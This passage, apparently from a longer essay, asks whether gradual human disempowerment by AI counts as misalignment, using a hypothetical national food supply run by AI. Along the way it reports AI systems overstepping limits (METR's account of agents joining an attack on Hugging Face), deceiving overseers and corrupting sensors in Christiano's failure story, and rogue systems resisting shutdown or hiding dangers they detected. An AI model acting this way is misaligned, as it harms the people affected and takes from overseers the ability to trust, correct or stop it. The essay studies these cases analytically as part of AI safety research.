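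Alignment can improve even as humans lose control. Bales observes that a cruel dictator's loss of control differs from a democracy's. If AI systems took over from the dictator and fed everyone properly, humans would lose power to AI, but the results would be closer to what people wanted.

| Case | Do people get what they want? | Can they change course? |
|---|---|---|
| Comfortable population | Yes, unless they want something their lost influence puts out of reach | No |
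| Chosen handover | Most of the voters do, but their children may not | No |
| Shifted preferences | Yes, by their present tastes | Only if the alternatives still exist |
| Dictatorship | Most do not | The dictator can, but his subjects cannot |

### The kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit gave a reason why the comfortable population might still have something to complain about. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argued that people are free only if nobody has unchecked power over them, so it is not enough for the powerful to leave them alone. A slave with a kind master might never receive an order he dislikes, but he is still a slave because everything he has depends on the master staying kind. Philosophers call freedom from unchecked power *non-domination*.

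Pettit's standard is stricter than some others. Bales discusses Allen's view that power over people does not dominate them if it benefits them. Bales himself holds that it does dominate them unless the powerful use it in order to benefit them, although the benefits may outweigh the harm of being dominated. An AI system that faithfully looked after people could meet both of these standards, but it would fail Pettit's if people had no effective way to contest what it did.

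Bales focuses on domination that AI systems actively exercise. He thinks unexercised domination would follow fairly easily once AI systems were as powerful as he assumes, but not automatically, because the systems might set up institutions that stopped any of them from using power over people illegitimately. He considers this unlikely because he assumes that the systems don't care about human flourishing. A success-based account doesn't make that assumption, so it is easier to imagine such safeguards there. But if the AI systems could abolish the safeguards whenever they liked, people would still depend on the systems' goodwill.

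Pettit held that only an agent, whether a person or an organised group, can dominate people, so an impersonal market cannot. In the food story, the voters want their farms back, but no one could restore them just by choosing to. The chains come closer to dominating people, because the country would run short of food in nine days if they all stopped supplying it. Pettit's idea of non-domination explains what is wrong with depending on a powerful company or AI system, but not what is wrong with being stuck in a market that nobody runs. Chin and colleagues' definition of control does cover that case.

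### If people want control

A defender of the reduction claim can reply that people want a say over their future as well as good food, so a system that takes away their say fails to give them something they want. The loss of control is then itself a misalignment, however good the food is. This reply fits Kulveit and colleagues' definition of alignment and matches how many people would feel. Voters who had happily chosen the imported food might be furious to learn that their votes could have made no difference.

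However, the defender's reply makes misalignment depend on how people feel about the loss. Suppose two neighbouring countries have the same food, the same AI systems and the same inability to go back, but only people in the first care about being able to change course. Both countries have lost the same abilities, yet on this reply only the first country's food supply is misaligned.

In the first country, the reduction claim is true by definition. Control is one of the things people want, so losing it counts as misalignment no matter what anyone discovers about the food supply. In the second country, the claim is false because people have lost control but nothing is misaligned.

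Some people could plausibly care little about control. Kulveit and colleagues remark that for most of history, many cultures would have found the modern Western emphasis on individuality and freedom wrong or incomprehensible. But their remark is about individuals, and a culture that cared little for personal freedom might still have cared a great deal about governing itself.

People can also stop wanting control. Großmann describes such a change, a shift towards accepting AI systems that act on their own. If it happened in the first country, the misalignment would fade away even though nobody had regained any control. An AI adviser could remove the misalignment entirely by persuading people not to mind the loss of control.

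The defender could use the preferences that people had before AI influenced them, but would then need a reason to rank old preferences above new ones, since people sometimes change their minds for good reasons. Adding control to the outside standard of human interests would cover both countries, but again only by definition.

The defender could instead accept the result and say that people who don't want control lose nothing that matters when it goes. That may well be right about how bad the loss is for them, but someone who never listens to music can still go deaf, and may later wish to hear. The second country's children might grow up wanting farms around their towns, and would have no more chance of getting them than the children across the border.

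## What the choice of description changes in practice

In the food story, the agriculture minister's remedy depends on what she thinks caused the problem, whether or not she calls it misalignment. If she believes the country got stuck because it had lost its trained buyers, she would want to pay for a reserve of buyers. If she came to believe that the ministry's AI system had detected the danger but not reported it, she would pay engineers to test the system instead.

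The choice of words can still have effects. A foundation that funds only "AI alignment" might reject the minister's plan under one title and accept it under another. A law that makes companies assess "loss of control" applies to whatever its definition includes. So it helps to ask, for each supposed consequence, whether someone who changed the word but kept the same beliefs about causes could have reason to act differently.

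### Research on models and research on institutions

Most technical work on alignment concerns AI models. In one common method, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give more answers like the preferred ones. In another, developers write down principles and use them to generate feedback for training. Großmann describes both as attempts to turn a broad goal into an engineering problem. Neither method would have kept any human buyers in practice in the food story. A funder who associates "misalignment" with these methods could therefore spend a great deal without helping the country in that story.

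Kulveit and colleagues also use the word "misaligned", but they apply it to economies and states, and few of their proposals concern training models. The proposals follow from their theory of implicit alignment, so someone who accepted the theory but preferred to call the problem a structural risk would have reason to do the same research.

*Gradual Disempowerment* proposes measuring people's loss of influence separately in the economy, culture and politics. Economists could estimate AI's share of GDP as a category distinct from labour and capital, what fraction of major corporate decisions are made mainly by AI, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. In culture, researchers could measure how much popular content AI produces and how many people have close relationships with AI systems. In politics, they could track the complexity of new laws, as a rough sign of whether people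 can still understand them, and the role of AI systems in courts, policymaking and security services.

In the food story, such figures would have shown early on how much the country had delegated, but not whether it could still go back. A yearly drill, in which the chains bought food for a week without AI, would test that more directly. Shoppers might have noticed nothing during the first drill but found empty shelves by the tenth. Kulveit and colleagues leave open how to distinguish AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence, and where the tipping points are.

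Kulveit and colleagues suggest that governments limit AI's influence by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI ownership of assets, and taxing the revenue that AI generates. They expect these measures to be mostly stopgaps. Each reduces the value that AI could produce, and the larger the reduction, the more companies gain by evading the rule. If only some countries adopt the rules, the strongest economies may end up being in countries where people have the least influence.

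Part of the tax revenue would subsidise human participation in important industries. According to the theory of implicit alignment, however, a subsidised job protects people less than a job that somebody needs done, because a government that pays for unnecessary work can stop paying. The subsidy would still preserve skills. In the food story, a few hundred subsidised buyers would have had little bargaining power, but after the referendum the country could have used them to train others. Whether subsidies are a good remedy therefore depends on whether a society is trapped more by lost bargaining power or by lost skill, and the choice of description doesn't settle that.

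Other proposals to strengthen people's influence include faster and more representative democratic procedures, AI outputs that people can understand, and conditional prediction markets, in which people bet on what would happen if a government adopted a given policy. Kulveit and colleagues also propose AI delegates that would represent people's interests faithfully and keep up with other AI systems. A supporter of the hidden-failure view would probably start with the delegates, because an honest adviser might have warned the minister in time. This part of the work on institutions would depend on the methods that developers now use to align models.

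### What "solved" would cover

The choice of description matters more when a policy depends on it. Großmann quotes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that warns of human extinction from AI, as arguing that people should stop all AI development until "the alignment problem has been solved". The definition of "solved" determines when development could restart, and therefore which dangers people would still face at that point.

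The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines the problem narrowly in the first essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*. He says an AI system has gone rogue if it seeks power in ways neither its user nor its designer intended, for instance by resisting shutdown or lying about its abilities. People lose control, in his sense, if rogue systems become the dominant actors on the planet. They solve the alignment problem if they avoid this, build AI agents vastly better than human experts at almost every mental task, and can safely get the main benefits of those agents' abilities.

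Carlsmith does not count voluntary transfers of power to AI as losses of control. In his most extreme case, people have handed all the companies, governments, courts and armies to AI systems, and people lose control only if those systems then go rogue. He still thinks such a handover matters, because AI systems that already run the police and the army can coerce people more easily. His definition also requires only that some people could get the benefits of AI, so it could be met even if a totalitarian government then used AI mainly for bad purposes.

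If development resumed once people had met this standard, events like those in the food story could follow, but people would have better help dealing with them. Carlsmith cares most about getting safe advice from such systems on managing the transition to advanced AI, including how to govern it and how rivals could coordinate. Greenblatt's argument suggests that this advice might be enough, while Kulveit would ask whether the advisers served ordinary citizens or the institutions that owned them.

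On the broad definition, people would also have to ensure that economies and states kept serving them even when they were no longer needed. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, so a halt to AI development that lasted until alignment was solved in this sense would have no foreseeable end. Someone could reasonably support either this or the shorter halt implied by the narrow definition, but they are different policies, and "until alignment is solved" could mean either.

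Großmann objects to treating alignment as a problem with a permanent solution. He cites mathematical results that limit any general method for checking whether an AI system will behave as required on every possible input. For some kinds of system, no such method can always give the right answer. These are worst-case results, so engineers may still be able to verify a restricted system for a narrow task. But the results count against a policy of waiting for one certificate that covers every system and every use. Großmann recommends continuing alignment work alongside political and institutional measures.

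A stop on development would also leave existing AI systems in use. If the chains in the food story already had adequate buying systems, human buyers would keep losing their skills even after development stopped. Campaigners could address this by naming their conditions instead of relying on one word. They could demand, for example, that AI systems obey every shutdown order in independent tests and that essential services be able to run for six months without AI. People could support both conditions without agreeing that both concern alignment.

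### Who must answer for the outcome

Critch and Russell, in *TASRA* (2023), sorted large-scale AI risks by accountability. They asked whose actions lead to a harm, whether those people act as one, and whether they act deliberately. Their answers give six types of risk:

1. Many people create the harm together, and none of them is uniquely accountable. Critch and Russell call this diffusion of responsibility.
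2. An AI system has a much bigger effect than its creators expected.
3. An AI system that its creators meant to have a big effect has a worse one than they expected.
4. The creators knowingly allow widespread harm as a side effect of seeking something else, such as profit. Critch and Russell call this willful indifference.
5. Criminals use AI as a weapon.
6. States use AI as a weapon.

They use the production web to illustrate diffusion of responsibility. In a passage Kulveit and colleagues quote, they add that preventing such cases depends on effective regulatory foresight and coordination.

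The food story fits diffusion of responsibility too. But suppose that in the tenth year, a manager at the largest chain warned its owners that the country would soon be unable to buy food without AI, and the owners hid the warning to avoid the cost of training staff. Their part in the outcome would look like willful indifference. Responsibility would change because of what the owners knew and did, even though the food, the farms, the referendum and the degree of misalignment between the food supply and the voters would stay the same.

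The description can still influence whom people think to blame. "AI misalignment" draws attention to the company that built the buying system, even though the system did what the chain asked. "A misaligned society" seems to spread the blame over everybody, so in practice nobody may be held responsible. Rohin Shah had a similar complaint about the term "structural". A chain with a warning buried in its files would benefit if people called the problem "structural" or blamed "a misaligned society". An investigator who started with Critch and Russell's questions would be more likely to find the warning.

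People sometimes also have to pay for harm without being at fault. Many countries make manufacturers pay for injuries that defective products cause, even if they took reasonable care. Similarly, Parliament in the food story could charge the chains for a reserve of trained buyers without accusing them of wrongdoing, much as the regulator in the ten-firm model charges firms for the harm they do to others. A supporter of the no-failure view could therefore agree that the chains should pay.

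Parliament could also legally require the ministry to keep the country able to buy food without AI. The new law would change the verdict on the same conduct.

### What official definitions include

The choice of words matters most directly in official definitions, because they determine what governments and companies must assess. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defined loss of control as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. A strict reading of this definition excludes the food story, since each buying system remains under its owner's control.

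But the same report describes *passive* loss of control. As *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* summarises it, people delegate important decisions to AI because of competition or because they trust it, and the decisions then become too complex or opaque for effective oversight. The ministry's official with four hundred signatures a day matches this description well. But passive loss of control fits poorly under the report's heading of malfunctions, because no machine has to malfunction. The 2026 edition also lists loss of control as a malfunction, but it treats risks to human autonomy, including overreliance on AI, as systemic. A success-based account could therefore fall partly under each heading.

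The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks that they must assess. The code defines it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and its possible causes include misalignment, deception and power-seeking. In the food story, every owner can direct and modify their system. The minister could order a shutdown, although food would run short in nine days. A lawyer could argue that people have lost the ability to shut a system down if doing so would leave them short of food, but the code mainly concerns the model's behaviour.

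Companies' frameworks focus even more closely on the model. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* covers misaligned models that might interfere with operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 tracks AI self-improvement, partly because rapid progress could outpace the company's oversight and endanger human control of the AI system itself. Neither document requires a company to ask whether its customers could still manage without its product.

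Researchers who follow these definitions collect different evidence from researchers who study passive loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence* reviews 19 studies of eight properties of AI systems, such as strategic deception and autonomous replication, and rates the evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible". This rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of losing control. The review leaves out passive loss of control to concentrate on loss of control to AI systems that seek power, which it describes as the most severe kind and the hardest to reverse. It also takes the developer's point of view, from which a perfectly aligned system remains controllable. Each system in the food story is aligned and controllable in this sense, but the country still can't get its farms back.

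The review mentions another scheme, by Stix and co-authors, which sorts loss of control into three degrees by how severe the consequences are and how difficult they are to end. In the lowest degree, the consequences are neither severe nor lasting. In the middle one, they are severe but people can end them, and in the highest, they are both severe and lasting. The scheme has no category for mild consequences that nobody can end, which may be where a well-fed country that cannot change course belongs. Adding that category would help regulators notice such cases, whether or not they called them misalignment.

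However, adding passive loss of control to companies' duties wouldn't be enough. The firm that sells the buying software doesn't know how many trained buyers the country has left, or whether rival products have replaced the rest, but a food ministry could find out.

### Two causes and one label

Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, posted in 2021 soon after Critch published the production web, describes another loss of control. AI systems run factories, manage investments and design weapons, and people judge them by results because they can no longer follow how the systems work. Early on, an AI financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report false earnings. People respond with more sensors, more audits and heavier penalties, so the systems learn to avoid anything that would later look bad.

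In Christiano's story, people become healthier and richer, but they can't tell real warnings from false ones. For a time, the United States could still shut the machines down, but it would become militarily irrelevant unless China did the same. Eventually the machines corrupt the sensors, replace the data with good news, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. Christiano said in the discussion of the story that every machine in it was misaligned, because each tried to make things look good and none cared whether people got what they wanted.

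Critch presented his story as a failure of coordination, and Christiano presented his as a failure of intent alignment. Rohin Shah compared the two in a comment and thought that both failures made each story much more plausible. He didn't find the stories very plausible if people eliminated either failure or made it much less severe, and Critch agreed.

In Christiano's story, honest AI systems would have explained the danger while people could still act on it. Countries that could make and check agreements could have stopped together while people still understood the factories. Either would probably have prevented the ending, so the lack of honest AI systems and the countries' inability to make and check agreements should both count as real causes.

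Suppose there is a 50 percent chance of a serious failure of intent alignment and a 40 percent chance of a serious failure of coordination. If the two are independent and disaster requires both, the chance of disaster is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 percent. Eliminating either failure would remove all of that risk. If we attribute to each failure the risk that eliminating it would remove, the total is 40 percentage points, twice the actual risk.

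In a different part of the debate, Critch mentioned the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing credit among causes. It averages what each cause contributes over every order in which the causes could be added. Here, the first cause added contributes nothing and the second contributes everything. Each comes second in half of the orders, so each gets half the credit. This avoids counting the same risk twice, but it still gives no reason to name the disaster after one cause.

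An equal share of the credit also doesn't mean that people should spend equally on both. Suppose a fixed budget could cut the chance of an alignment failure from 50 to 40 percent, or the chance of a coordination failure from 40 to 20 percent. The first option would leave a 16 percent chance of disaster and the second a 10 percent chance, so coordination would be the better investment, though with other numbers alignment would be. The model also leaves out how one kind of work can help the other. For example, an agreement to slow down would give researchers more time to work on alignment.

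In 2021, Shah's best guess was that additional technical research would do more good on intent alignment, all else equal, though he added that a researcher's own interest in the subject probably mattered more. Critch welcomed this and said he wanted people to work on both problems, because almost everyone worried about extinction from AI was working on alignment and almost nobody on cooperation. Shah later said Critch had persuaded him that deciding which was better wasn't very important. They could agree on what caused the disaster and still disagree about which problem the next researcher should work on.

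People usually single out the cause they think somebody could have changed. An engineer who takes international rivalry for granted will blame the failure to build honest machines, while a diplomat who takes imperfect machines for granted will blame the lack of a treaty. One participant in the debate over Critch's story objected to calling cooperation itself the problem, because people always need to cooperate to solve some other problem. If so, poor coordination appears in almost every story of disaster, and "coordination failure" becomes nearly as broad a label as "misalignment".

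Shah's comment gives the hidden-failure view some support in these two stories, since both end in death or complete disempowerment and he found them implausible without a failure of intent alignment. That support doesn't extend to the food story, in which the AI systems have no such failure. The food story also has two causes, poor coordination and lost skills. An early law on trained buyers would have dealt with the lost skills even if competition had continued.

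### Competition among AI developers

Anthropic once pledged in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The version of the policy that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

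If every leading developer would pause only when it had a significant lead, none would pause in a close race, even if all of them wanted to. Each could instead promise to pause if the others did. This would let them all stop together, but only if each could check that its rivals had stopped.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. The news agency ANI reported that month that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed on the need to pace development and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says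 Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

A company can sometimes hold back on its own despite competition. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused part of its training for two weeks that summer. But a delay of a few weeks sets a company back much less than a pause with no fixed end, so this pause doesn't show that a company could stop for as long as safety required.

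The three positions on where the failure lies suggest different remedies.

| Description | Where the failure lies | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The industry as a whole is misaligned | In a race that moves faster than many people want, including some who run the companies | An agreement or law that slows every company at once |
| Nothing failed | Nowhere, if each company served its owners within the law | New legal duties, because the existing ones did not require a pause |
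| A component failed | In AI systems that exceed their instructions, or in a company that abandoned a pledge | Better training and testing, and pledges that companies cannot drop at will |

Good evidence supports the last description. Großmann cites an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. METR called the attack a misalignment incident because agents recognised that it was outside what their developers intended and took part anyway. One agent noted that its task was impossible and that its peers were already attacking, and concluded that it should continue. The account based on a race among developers therefore combines a failure of intent alignment with difficulty in coordinating, as Christiano's story does, and is not purely success-based.

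The remedies also overlap. Outside evaluators could discover that an AI system exceeds its instructions, which matters most to supporters of the hidden-failure view. They could also check whether a company had really paused, which a joint agreement would depend on. Someone who thinks nobody has yet failed could also support evaluators, because a regulator can't enforce a new duty without information. Supporters of all three views can also back a law that binds every developer, though those who hold the hidden-failure view would direct it mainly at unsafe systems and broken commitments.

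If evaluators found after several years that every leading AI system reliably did what its developer intended, someone who attributed the risk of losing control only to the systems would see little reason to keep limiting the pace of AI development. Someone worried about competition itself would expect companies to keep handing decisions to those systems, perhaps faster than before because the systems had become trustworthy. The case for keeping a limit would then depend on whether people could still take those decisions back.
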